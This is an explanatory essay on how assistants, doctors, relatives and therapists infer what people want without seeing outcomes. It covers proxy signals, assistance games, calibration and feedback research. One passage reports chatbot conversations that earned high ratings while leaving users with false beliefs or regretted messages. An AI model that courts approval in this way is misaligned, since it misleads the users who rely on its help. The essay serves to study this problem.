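# Learning what people want without ever seeing the outcome, and what is lost by deferring to them

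## What an assistant sees when it cannot see outcomes

People often rely on doctors, therapists, careers advisers and, lately, chatbots to help them get what they want. The helper has to work out what that is from what the person says and does. It usually doesn't see the *outcome*, meaning what happened to the person as a result of the help, judged by what that person values. Researchers in medicine, psychology, forecasting and artificial intelligence have all asked whether a helper in that position can improve, what is lost by letting the person decide, and how confident the helper can justifiably be.

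Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to leave her job. She describes a manager who ignores her, a mortgage, and an offer from a smaller firm. The chatbot suggests taking the offer. She presses the thumbs-up button and never returns to the subject. A year later she may be thriving at the smaller firm, out of work because it folded, or still in her old job because she changed her mind that evening. The chatbot's record is the same in each case and contains only her question, its answer and her thumbs-up.

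The thumb is a *proxy signal*, something the assistant observes in place of the outcome. Other proxy signals are choices, orders, vetoes and the reports people sometimes send later. Each carries some information about what the person wants, but may not match how things turn out.

### Where the signals part from the outcome

Even choices that people have to live with may mislead an assistant about what suits them. For *Heads or Tails* (2020), the economist Steven Levitt set up a website where people tossed a virtual coin over a decision they could not make, and he surveyed them two and six months later. On important decisions, people whose coin came up for a change reported being happier after six months than people whose coin came up for staying put. If people on the fence chose well, the two groups should have been about equally happy, so Levitt suspects that people are too cautious about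 big changes. An assistant that takes "she stayed" to mean "staying suited her" would mistake that caution for a preference. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. For quitting a job, the most popular important question with 2,186 tosses, Levitt's estimate is 5.2 points on a ten-point happiness scale, with a standard error of 2.3, because the coin shifted the share who quit by only about seven percentage points.

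People tell an assistant what they want before anyone knows how it will turn out. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In one cluster of about fifty cases, users had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached to partners, relatives and exes. Claude had done what they asked, but many immediately regretted sending them. "I should have listened to my own intuition," one wrote.

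A veto creates a different problem. If the woman tells her assistant not to send the resignation letter, nobody will ever see what the letter would have led to. Larrick and Feiler (2015) point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that managers constantly face this problem, because they learn how the people they hired perform but almost never how the rejected candidates would have done. An assistant that practises *deference*, letting the person's order or veto decide the action in place of its own estimate, misses many such outcomes.

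Ratings come earliest, often before the person has acted on anything. Sharma and colleagues found a higher share of thumbs-up than average in conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, moral judgements adopted from the chatbot, or actions at odds with their own values. Developers also use ratings to train chatbots, so this mismatch between ratings and outcomes matters for other users too. Ratings can also change for reasons that have little to do with how well the help fits the person. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a language model on five consecutive days. How useful and competent they found the model depended more on repeated exposure than on whether it had personal information about them.

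That leaves the user's later report, which is the closest most assistants could get to seeing the outcome. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a trial at the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 people. Most of them spent twenty minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o, while a control group talked with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of the first group said they had followed the advice. When asked how the advice had affected how they felt, those who had followed it gave ratings about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not.

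People in the hobby group who had followed whatever suggestions came up reported the same one-point advantage, and the two groups did not differ on a broad measure of well-being at follow-up. Three weeks is a short time in which to judge a career move, so the trial does not prove that the advice was worthless. It does show that many people can sincerely report that they followed advice and it helped, without their reports being evidence that the advice did more good than a conversation about hobbies.

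Levitt's surveys found something similar. People's belief two months after the coin toss that they had made the correct decision correlated only 0.18 with their happiness at that time and 0.10 with their happiness at six months. These figures combine all the questions, including minor ones such as whether to dye one's hair, and the correlation is somewhat stronger for more important decisions. Many people also never answered, even though the study was designed to follow up with them. The 2,186 tosses about quitting a job produced 1,362 replies at two months.

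### Reading a signal takes a model of the person

To learn from a signal, the assistant needs a *model of the person*, an assumption about how someone's choices, orders or ratings depend on what that person wants. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose interpreting nearly all signals as choices from a set of options, including options that nobody spelled out. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot should infer that the person prefers stopping there to whatever it was about to do. Someone who pushes a robot's arm aside could have pushed it in many other directions. Under this approach, approval means that the person liked what the robot did at least as much as what they had expected it to do. The chatbot could then infer from the woman's thumbs-up that its answer met her expectations, but not that she should leave.

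The recipe also needs a rule for how reliably people choose. Jeon and colleagues use a standard one, in which the probability of picking an option is proportional to exp(β × reward). *Reward* measures how good an outcome is for the person, and β measures how closely that person's choices track it. At β = 0 people choose at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the best option.

What the assistant infers from the woman's choice depends heavily on β. Suppose it thinks leaving is equally likely to be one unit of reward better or one unit worse for her, and then it sees her leave. If it assumes β = 1, its belief that leaving was better for her rises from 50% to 73%. If it assumes β = 3, the belief rises to 95%. The assistant cannot tell from a single departure which β is right.

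More data would help with that ignorance, but some errors in the model of the person, called *misspecification*, do not shrink with more data of the same kind. Suppose a woman habitually stays put when leaving would be better, as Levitt suspects many people do. An assistant that assumes people mostly choose what is best for them will treat each further year in her job as more evidence that it suits her.

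### The assistance game

AI researchers formalize this predicament as an *assistance game*, in which a person and an assistant share one reward function that only the person knows. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to two papers, from 2014 and 2016, that introduced it under other names.

1. Chance draws a starting state *s* (her job, her savings, the offer) and a reward parameter θ, which encodes what she cares about, such as how she weighs security against interesting work. She knows θ. The assistant knows only how likely each possible θ was at the start.
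2. The person takes an action *a* and the assistant takes an action *b*.
3. Both receive the same reward, R(*s*, *a*, *b*; θ).
4. The state changes, with probabilities that depend on *s*, *a* and *b*, and the players move again. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

Both players try to maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards. The person can base actions on the state and θ, while the assistant can use only the history so far, which consists of past states and both players' past actions. This history does not include rewards. The assistant "receives" a reward in the third step only in the sense that the reward counts towards its score, which it never sees. It can therefore learn about θ only by watching what the person does.

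Laidlaw and colleagues built such a game in a version of Minecraft, where θ is the plan of a house and each block that either player correctly places or removes earns one point. There are more than 10^400 possible plans. In one episode the assistant built the walls too high, the other player removed one block, and the assistant removed the rest of the excess. It had learned to do this in simulated games, where the software had the plan and could calculate the reward for every move. No software has such a plan for the woman with the job offer. The game also assumes that she knows θ herself, which may not be true of people as undecided as those Levitt studied.

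### Calibration and discrimination

An assistant that cannot see outcomes can still attach a probability to its advice. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. For example, about 80% of the claims that a calibrated forecaster holds with 80% confidence prove true. Larrick and Feiler cite weather forecasters as the model case, since it rained on 90% of the occasions when they had forecast a 90% chance of rain. More typically, people who feel 90% sure of a prediction are right about 70% of the time, which is *overconfidence*, or confidence that exceeds accuracy.

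Calibration alone is a weak standard. Forecasts should also separate events that happen from those that do not, which is called *discrimination*. The Brier score reflects both. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

Suppose 100 people leave their jobs, and a year later 60 are glad they did. Three advisers had each estimated every person's probability of being glad.

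| Adviser | Forecasts | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% for all 100 | 60 were glad | 0.24 |
| Second | 90% for 50 people, 30% for the other 50 | 45 and 15 were glad | 0.15 |
| Third | 100% and 0% for the same two groups | 45 and 15 were glad | 0.20 |

The first adviser is perfectly calibrated but useless, because everyone gets the same number. The second is just as well calibrated and can tell people apart. The third sorts people exactly as the second does and is overconfident about both groups, but still gets a better Brier score than the first. So an overconfident adviser can have a good Brier score, and a well-calibrated one may know nothing that distinguishes one person from another. Filling in the last column took 100 outcomes. An adviser who never learns the outcomes cannot compute any of these figures, including the 60% that the first adviser relied on.

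### When experience earns trust

Even without a score for someone's judgments, one can ask how that person learned to make them. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had reached opposite views of expert intuition, spent several years on that question. They expected to disagree about most of it but found that they mostly agreed, as they report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009).

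Klein admired experts from the start. He had studied fire commanders, who usually considered only one plan, drawn from more than a decade of experience. They imagined carrying it out and, if it seemed workable, acted on it. Researchers who shared his approach also studied nurses who could spot infections in newborns before blood tests came back positive. Kahneman started out as a sceptic. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he had assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he could tell how each would turn out. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt that he knew each candidate, an effect he named the illusion of validity.

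They agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the cues available to the judge have a stable relation to what happens next. The judge must also have had a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Burning buildings and sick infants meet the first condition, but the future price of a single share does not, however experienced the trader is. A judge's confidence is a poor substitute for either condition, because it tends to depend on how consistent the available information is, and weak evidence that repeats itself is very consistent.

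Kahneman and Klein add that many professionals are skilled in only some parts of their work and cannot easily tell which. Kahneman's examples are finance professionals, intelligence analysts and psychotherapists, who get plenty of feedback on short-term results but little on long-term ones. Similarly, a chatbot's developers learn within seconds whether a user liked an answer about leaving a job, but learn almost nothing about the user's following year.

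The psychologist Robin Hogarth called the two kinds of learning environment *kind* and *wicked*. In Larrick and Feiler's account, a kind environment gives clear and immediate feedback, as tennis does, while the feedback in a wicked one is distorted, ambiguous or late. Kahneman and Klein use "wicked" more narrowly, for environments where people learn the wrong lessons from experience. Their example, which Hogarth borrowed from the physician Lewis Thomas, is an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and made his own predictions come true.

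Having no feedback and having misleading feedback cause different problems. Larrick and Feiler report that people who get no feedback can greatly overestimate their own performance, but soon lower their estimates when they expect an accurate result. That expectation would not have made the typhoid doctor less confident, because he saw plenty of outcomes and they kept confirming his predictions. A careers adviser who tells a wavering client that the job is hopeless, and later hears that the client has come to hate it, may be in a similar position.

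Three questions apply to any helper that works without seeing outcomes, whether a surgeon or a robot in a mathematical model. What does it see? Does its help improve, or only the signals it receives? How does its confidence compare with its accuracy?

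## Doctors who seldom learn how their patients fared or what they wanted

A doctor who tells a coughing patient that it is only bronchitis may never find out whether that was right. If the patient gets worse, they may go to a hospital or another doctor, and the first doctor may not hear about it. If they get better, that proves little, because most coughs clear up whatever the diagnosis. Even if the patient dies, the doctor may not learn what was wrong, since without an autopsy the stated cause of death can be another guess. A doctor who assumes they were right whenever they hear nothing more will come to overestimate their own accuracy.

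Tests fill some of the gap, but doctors decide whom to test. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 people with coughs, of whom 50 have pneumonia. 25 of those 50 have a fever, and so do 75 of the people without pneumonia. A doctor who believes that pneumonia always causes a fever X-rays the 100 feverish patients and finds 25 cases. Every case the doctor has confirmed had a fever, so the belief looks sound. The other 25 people with pneumonia go home without an X-ray. Seeing another 1,000 patients won't correct the belief, because the doctor will choose whom to X-ray in the same way.

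In *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic*, Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski (1981) studied physicians at an outpatient clinic who relied on chest X-rays to diagnose pneumonia but did not order them for every patient who had it. When judging new patients, the physicians favoured the symptoms and signs that seemed typical of the cases their own X-rays had confirmed. The features typical of all the pneumonia cases would have predicted the disease more accurately.

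Such errors can spread beyond one clinic. According to *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis*, if doctors recognize severe cases more reliably than mild ones, or cases in one demographic group more reliably than in another, the accumulated records will misrepresent how common a disease is and how it presents. Doctors who consult those records will repeat the errors and add to them.

### How sure doctors are, and how often they are right

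*Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (1981, reprinted in a 2009 collection), by the same two researchers, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, examined the probabilities physicians had in mind while treating patients with possible pneumonia. Like the careers adviser who could tell clients apart but gave them the wrong percentages, the physicians overestimated the probability of pneumonia but were sensitive to how much more one symptom reveals than another. They also seemed to take proper account of how common the disease was.

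Doctors can overestimate the probability of disease by a large margin. *Overconfidence Erases Doc Advantage*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, cites a study in which doctors were on average 88% confident that a patient had pneumonia, when only 20% of such patients did. That figure is second-hand, but a more recent survey also found overestimates. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan and colleagues (2021) asked practitioners at outpatient clinics in eight US states to estimate the probability of disease in four common situations, before and after a test. The typical estimate was too high in almost every case, according to the Lown Institute's *Clinicians consistently overestimate disease risk, study finds*. For a 35-year-old smoker with a positive chest X-ray, practitioners put the probability of pneumonia at 95%, when the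 evidence supports 65% at most. For a healthy 45-year-old woman with a positive mammogram and no risk factors, they put the probability of breast cancer at 50%, when the true figure is below 10%.

Even a good test like the mammogram can mislead. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 such women have breast cancer, and the test picks up 4 of them but also flags 70 of the 995 who are healthy. Then only 4 of the 74 women who test positive, or about 5%, have cancer. A family doctor who heard how every follow-up test turned out would eventually notice that most of these women didn't have cancer, but a doctor who referred them elsewhere and heard only about the ones with cancer would have no way to notice this.

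One defence of these doctors is that missing a disease is usually worse than treating someone who does not have it. If missing pneumonia is nine times as bad as giving needless antibiotics, a doctor should treat whenever the probability exceeds 10%. Treating a patient whose real chance is 20% would then be right, but the doctor does not need to believe it is 88% to make that decision. The inflated figure does harm when someone else relies on it, such as a patient deciding whether to have an operation. Treatment also hides the error, because a patient who never had pneumonia takes the antibiotics and recovers, which makes the diagnosis look correct.

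Doctors might still be able to tell which of their diagnoses are likely to be wrong. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, a randomized experiment, tested internal medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) on cases with known diagnoses. Residents rated the cases they got wrong as more complex than the ones they got right, and reported putting more effort into them. But differences in residents' average confidence accounted for only about 3% of the variation in their average accuracy. Residents wanted to consult further resources in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, but the difference could be due to chance.

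A European study of facial melanoma, *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, compared participants at four levels of experience. Those with less than a year of experience most often rated a lesion difficult and said they were not confident, while each of the more experienced groups most often rated it easy and said they were confident. Accuracy roughly followed perceived difficulty but did not seem to follow confidence. So doctors in both studies had some sense of which cases were hard, but their confidence should not be taken as a measure of accuracy.

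### Whether years of practice help

Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care*, searched for every study published between 1966 and June 2004 that related doctors' age or years in practice to the quality of their work. They found 59 articles with 62 sets of results. In 45 of the 62, doctors with more years in practice did worse on some or all measures. Thirteen showed no association, two showed performance rising and then falling, and only two favoured experience on any measure. The studies measured quality in too many different ways to be combined into one estimate, so these counts indicate how often experience went with worse care but not how much worse it was.

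Most of the studies also did not look at what happened to patients. Twelve tested doctors' knowledge, and all twelve found that it declined with experience. Another 43 checked whether doctors followed accepted standards for diagnosis, screening, prevention or treatment. Only seven measured health outcomes. Four of these found that more experienced doctors did worse on at least one measure, and three found no relationship. The strongest study, which covered 39,007 heart attack patients and 4,546 doctors, found that mortality rose by 0.5% for each year since the doctor had graduated.

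Choudhry and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that doctors acquire their "toolkits" in training and may not update them regularly. In one study they reviewed, of 1,211 doctors who treated heart attacks, those under 40 were more likely to know that aspirin and beta-blockers improve survival, and less likely to believe in preventive lidocaine, which research had discredited. Experience alone could hardly have corrected that belief, because a doctor who gave lidocaine saw some patients live and others die but could not see how many would have lived without it. Finding that out requires a comparison with similar untreated patients, which individual doctors almost never have.

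Older doctors may also have done worse than younger colleagues because of when they trained, and not because their skills had declined. Those who had practised for thirty years by 2004 had trained before medicine widely adopted evidence-based guidelines. They may have had strengths that the studies did not measure, such as a better manner with patients or better judgement in complicated cases. And researchers who found no link between age and performance may have been less likely to publish.

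Twelve years later, Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues (2017) published a much larger study of outcomes, *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US*. They analysed 736,537 hospital admissions of people aged 65 or over between 2011 and 2014. The 18,854 doctors were hospitalists, who care for people only while they are in hospital. Hospitalists work in scheduled shifts, so the day of admission largely determines which one a patient gets, and older doctors should not end up with sicker patients. The patients' recorded characteristics were similar across doctors of different ages.

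Within the same hospital, and after adjustment for remaining differences, the share of patients who died within 30 days of admission was 10.8% for doctors under 40, 11.1% for those in their forties, 11.3% for those in their fifties and 12.1% for those 60 or over. If the doctor's age caused the difference, moving patients from the oldest group of doctors to the youngest could prevent one death for every 77 patients moved.

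The gap depended on how many patients a doctor treated. Among hospitalists with fewer than about 90 admissions a year, the odds of a patient dying rose by 19% for every ten years of the doctor's age. Among those with roughly 90 to 200 admissions, the odds rose by 6%. Above 200 there was no detectable rise, and these doctors' patients also had the lowest mortality overall.

Tsugawa and colleagues point out that doctors whose skills are slipping may choose to take on fewer patients, or others may encourage them to, so the doctors who stayed busy may be those whose skills held up, whether or not they kept learning from their patients. Seeing many patients also doesn't mean learning how they fared. Hospitalists do not treat people after discharge, so a doctor with 300 admissions a year may hear no more about deaths at home than a doctor with 60. Outdated training also complicates the comparison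 between older and younger doctors. Hospital medicine became a recognized specialty only in the 1990s, so many of the older doctors may have started out in primary care, while their younger colleagues trained for hospital work from the beginning.

Later reviews do not support a general decline. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) covers research published after Choudhry and colleagues' search ended. Of its 63 evaluations, 27 at least partly favoured experience, 22 showed no association and 14 went at least partly against it. One would expect this reversal if the earlier results came from a generation with outdated training, and Choudhry and colleagues had suggested the gap might narrow as recently trained doctors grew older. But the newer studies did not all measure the same things as the old ones, and the clearest benefit of experience was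 in safety, particularly in surgery.

Heybati, Jacox and colleagues (2026), in *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes*, also found a difference between surgery and other care. Across 14 studies of surgeons, patients of older surgeons generally had lower mortality, whereas three studies of medical care gave some evidence in favour of younger doctors. This difference would fit Kahneman and Klein's condition that intuition needs quick, unambiguous feedback, since a surgeon can learn of bleeding or an infected wound within hours or days. It would also fit if surgeons with poor results stopped operating, so that only the better ones continued to an older age. It is uncertain whether older surgeons' patients do fare better, because Heybati and colleagues judged all 17 studies to have at least a moderate risk of bias, and another meta-analysis, *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality*,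 found higher mortality among patients of the oldest surgeons than among those of middle-aged ones, with a ratio of 1.14.

Years in practice are a poor guide to how good a doctor is. None of these studies measured how much the doctors learned about their patients' outcomes, so they cannot show that missing feedback is the reason.

### When survival is not what the patient wants

The mortality figures count every patient who was alive after 30 days as a success, but some patients would disagree, and for them survival is a sometimes misleading proxy for what they want. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* describes a study in which a majority of seriously ill people rated several conditions as equal to death or worse. These included incontinence, dependence on a breathing or feeding tube, and needing care from others. In another survey, most seriously ill patients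 said they would not choose a treatment that left them alive but with severe cognitive or functional impairment.

Doctors therefore need to know what a patient values as well as what is wrong with them, but they often don't know what the patient values. The same review cites a controlled trial that found substantial disagreement between the life-sustaining treatment patients wanted and what their clinicians thought they wanted. In a study at several centres, patients' stated preferences for end-of-life care agreed with the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time. Some of that mismatch may be because a doctor can know a patient's wishes and fail to write them down, but the patient's treatment may still depend on the written order. A doctor who has guessed wrong about what a patient on a ventilator wants is also unlikely to hear about it from the patient.

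### Relatives who choose for someone else

When patients can no longer make their own decisions, a relative usually decides for them. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, most people never write down their treatment preferences in advance, and existing documents often don't cover the situation that arises. In many countries the relative is supposed to apply *substituted judgment*, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen.

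Nobody can check directly whether a relative has done this correctly, so researchers use hypothetical cases. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that researchers ask a patient whether they would want a particular treatment in a given situation, such as a coma after a major stroke, and separately ask the relative to predict the patient's answer. A 2006 review of this research by Shalowitz and colleagues covered 16 studies with 151 such scenarios and 19,526 pairs of answers. More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive.

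*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that relatives predicted the patient's answer correctly 68% of the time. Relatives the patient had chosen as their surrogate did no better than those the law assigned.

Whether 68% is good depends on how predictable patients are. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of hypothetical strokes, included a scenario with a choice between tPA, a drug that dissolves clots, and no treatment. Patient and relative both said yes to the drug in 191 of 200 pairs and both said no in one, so relatives were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who said yes for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time.

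A statistic called kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance, given how often each group said yes:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of relatives said yes, so chance agreement is 0.975² + 0.025², or about 0.951. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is therefore (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. In a scenario about joining an experimental trial, where patients were much more divided, kappa was −0.02. These relatives knew what most people want, but their answers added almost no information about the particular patient.

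In Shalowitz and colleagues' review, families' discussing such decisions beforehand did not significantly improve accuracy, though some individual studies did find a benefit. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which prior discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy, and a 1997 study of 60 pairs in which relatives did better after listening to the patient discuss their values with a researcher. Both studies were small, but it is plausible that a guided conversation about values helps more than the usual family talk, in which someone says they would hate to be "a vegetable" and nobody asks which conditions they mean.

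Talking about end-of-life wishes has a more consistent effect on how sure relatives feel than on how accurate they are. In *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, the only apparent effect was that relatives were less likely to say they did not know what the patient wanted. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people drew on earlier conversations with their partner, which made them more confident that they were deciding correctly. If fewer relatives admit to not knowing but their accuracy stays the same, some of them were right to doubt and are now confident without good reason. The patient cannot correct them, and they may believe for years that they did what the patient wanted.

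Relatives may also make "wrong" choices without misreading the patient. The study of partners suggests that some mismatches reflect different attitudes to risk, and that people cannot set their own wishes aside entirely. In another study, 78% of those deciding for someone else gave more weight to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. Someone who overrides a parent's refusal of treatment because they expect the parent to be glad later is making a judgement that the hypothetical cases don't test.

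### Predicting preferences by computer

If relatives mostly know what people in general want, a statistical model might predict a patient's wishes as well as they do. Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed such a model, the Patient Preference Predictor, in 2014. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, researchers would survey large numbers of people about their age, religion, education, health, values and experiences, and ask what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations. For a patient who cannot say what they want, the model would then estimate the most likely preference from the answers of similar people.

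Critics object that a patient's treatment should depend on that person's own values, not on what others of the same age or religion tend to want. Earp and colleagues have proposed a more personal version in response. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, which criticizes the idea, describes it as a large language model fine-tuned on a patient's digital footprint, such as social media activity, to predict what that patient would choose.

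To test such a model, its developers need correct answers to compare it with. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* describes substituted judgment as asking what the patient would have decided in the current circumstances if they had had the capacity to decide. Nobody observes that decision. The available substitute is what healthy or less ill people say about imagined situations, which Rid and Wendler would also use to build their predictor. If a language model stated 80% confidence and matched 80% of those replies, it would be well calibrated to questionnaire answers, but we still wouldn't know whether it was calibrated to what patients would choose in the actual situation.

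Medical results cannot show whether a model correctly predicted what a patient wanted. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* notes that these decisions often involve no medically superior option, so the right choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits. If a model predicts that a patient would refuse a ventilator and the patient dies without one, the death does not show that the prediction was wrong, because the patient might have accepted that outcome.

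People also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. If 30% of people reversed their answer to a yes-or-no question by the time it mattered, a model that perfectly reproduced everyone's earlier answers would be right about 70% of the time, and more social media posts from before the change would not help. Relatives face the same limit. The essay argues that AI may still be more reliable than relatives, but adds that research has not yet compared the two on such changes. Its claim that relatives are no better than chance fits the stroke scenarios but is too sweeping for the wider evidence, where accuracy varies greatly between studies.

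### What happens when someone supplies feedback

Doctors can get some of the missing information if someone collects it for them. In *audit and feedback*, someone reviews a doctor's or hospital's work against explicit standards and reports the results back. A 2012 review by Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, covered 140 randomized trials of this method. According to *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods*, the review found a median improvement in compliance with recommended practice of 4.3 percentage points. If 60 of a doctor's 100 eligible patients had been getting a recommended drug, about 64 would get it after the feedback.

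The effects varied widely around the median. A quarter of the interventions produced improvements of 16 points or more, while another quarter had no effect or made things worse. Feedback tended to work better when doctors were doing badly to begin with, when a supervisor or colleague delivered it, when it was given more than once, and when it was given both in writing and in conversation. It also tended to work better when it included explicit targets and a plan for reaching them, so telling doctors that they are falling short may not be enough. These patterns come from comparing different trials, which may also have differed in other ways.

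More trials have not made the effect larger. The 2003 edition, which had 47 studies with comparable measures, found a median improvement of 7 points. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?* notes that three editions over about ten years reached much the same conclusion, and that researchers were still unsure when feedback helps most. One reason it gives for providing feedback is that health professionals have a limited ability to assess their own performance.

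Nearly all of this feedback concerns what doctors did, such as whether they prescribed aspirin after a heart attack, not how their patients fared. It can still lead to better outcomes, because other researchers have already compared patients who took aspirin with patients who did not. A doctor who follows a sound guideline benefits from outcomes observed in thousands of other patients. This works when the answer is much the same for most patients, but a doctor cannot learn from a guideline whether a particular patient would rather die than live on a ventilator. To give doctors feedback on that, an auditor would have to ask patients what they want while they can still answer and compare their replies with the orders in their records, as researchers did in the study that found 30.2% agreement.

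## Psychotherapists and the measured progress of their clients

Psychotherapists spend far more time with the people they help than most doctors do. A client may come every week for months and talk for an hour about how life is going. One might therefore expect therapists to know which clients are getting better, and to become more skilled with each client they treat. Psychologists can check both expectations because some clinics ask clients to fill in a questionnaire about their symptoms before every session.

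### Why a therapist's impression is a weak signal

Clients who feel worse may stop coming, and those who stay may be too polite to complain. In *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System* (2015), the psychologist Michael Lambert cites research in which clients watched videos of their own sessions and described how they had felt. The research suggests that clients deliberately hide negative reactions from their therapists.

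Suppose 100 people start therapy and 60 of them improve. Of the 40 who don't, 20 drop out early and 10 keep coming but say they are fine. The therapist sees the remaining 80 clients, of whom 70 seem to be doing well. The success rate looks like 88%, but it is actually 60%.

Even when clients really improve, therapy may not be the reason. According to Lambert, about 65% of treated clients in typical trials have a good outcome, but so do about 35% of people who spend the same period on a waiting list. A therapist never sees how a client would have done without treatment, and so may take credit for recoveries that would have happened anyway.

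Most of this research relies on the Outcome Questionnaire-45, or OQ-45, which Lambert began developing in 1992. Clients take about five minutes to rate how often 45 statements, such as "I feel blue" or "I have frequent arguments", applied to them over the past week. Totals run from 0 to 180, and higher scores mean more distress. A score of 63 or less counts as normal functioning, and a change of 14 points or more is too large to attribute to measurement error. Lambert is a partner in the company that sells the questionnaire and its software.

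The score is still a proxy. It depends on what clients are willing to report, and it covers distress, relationships and daily functioning, which may not be what a particular client cares about most. Someone who leaves an unhappy marriage may score worse for months and still be glad they left. But clients answer the same questions each time, so a clinic can compare this week's answers with those from the first session, which is hard for a therapist to do from memory.

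In *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2010) compared therapists' notes with their clients' OQ-45 scores at a university counselling centre that gave therapists no systematic feedback on scores. They found 70 sessions in which a client's score was at least 14 points worse than at the start. Only 15 of the notes on those sessions mentioned that the client had got worse, two recorded an improvement, and 41 did not comment on progress at all. Even when the score had worsened by 30 points or more since the previous session, therapists recorded the decline in only 13 of 41 such cases. Some therapists may have noticed a decline and not written it down, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the missing entries.

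### How therapists rate themselves and what they fail to foresee

*An Investigation of Self-Assessment Bias in Mental Health Providers* (Walfish, McAlister and colleagues, 2012) asked 500 American therapists in private practice how their skills compared with those of colleagues with similar credentials. The 129 who replied put themselves, on average, at the 80th percentile. A quarter chose the 90th percentile or higher, and nobody chose below the 50th. The respondents also thought that 77% of their clients improved and fewer than 4% got worse. Almost half said that none of their clients got worse.

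Walfish and colleagues compare these estimates with a study of about 6,000 clients in routine care, in which a third improved and 8% deteriorated. The comparison is loose because nobody measured how the respondents' own clients fared, and private clients may do better than others. Three-quarters of the therapists did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually good or unusually confident. The claim that no client ever gets worse is harder to defend. Walfish and colleagues also cite a study of 71 therapists in which even the most effective tenth had some clients who deteriorated.

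Kahneman described an illusion of validity in himself that persisted despite years of figures from the training school. Therapists who rate themselves at the 80th percentile have usually seen no such figures.

In *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk*, Hannan, Lambert and colleagues (2005) tested whether therapists can predict which clients will deteriorate. According to Lambert's later article, 20 trainees and 20 experienced professionals said after each session for three weeks whether they expected that client to leave therapy worse off than at the start. They knew that the researchers would use the OQ-45 to decide who had deteriorated, but could not see the scores. The researchers also reminded them that about 8% of clients would probably deteriorate.

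There were 550 clients, so 8% would have been 44. The therapists predicted that three would deteriorate. Forty did, including one of those three. A trainee had made that correct prediction, so the experienced professionals identified none of the cases. By Lambert's count, a statistical method using the clients' scores from the same period flagged 36 of the 40. But according to the original paper's abstract, the method identified all the clients who deteriorated, 85% of them by the third session.

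The therapists' predictions were correct for 509 of the 550 clients, or 92.5%. Predicting that no client would deteriorate would have been correct for 510. As with the relatives who guessed that a stroke patient would want the clot-dissolving drug, predictions can be highly accurate while reflecting almost no knowledge of the individual.

The therapists' poor predictions may partly reflect the yes-or-no question they were asked. A therapist who thinks a client has a 30% chance of getting worse should answer "no", because the client probably won't. If Hannan and colleagues had asked for probabilities, the therapists might have given higher ones to the clients who later deteriorated. But the therapists also misjudged how clients were doing at the time. They thought nearly 40% of the clients who reported more symptoms than at the start of therapy were doing better. According to Walfish and colleagues,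 they also expected a good outcome for 91% of clients, when only 40% had one.

The statistical method also makes errors. In six trials of such warnings that Lambert summarizes, about 20% of flagged clients deteriorated when nobody told their therapists about the alarm. About four in five alarms were therefore false in the sense that the client did not deteriorate, though some of those clients may have failed to improve. The risk for flagged clients is still much higher than the usual 8%, so an alarm gives a therapist good reason to ask the client what is going wrong.

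### Whether therapists improve with experience

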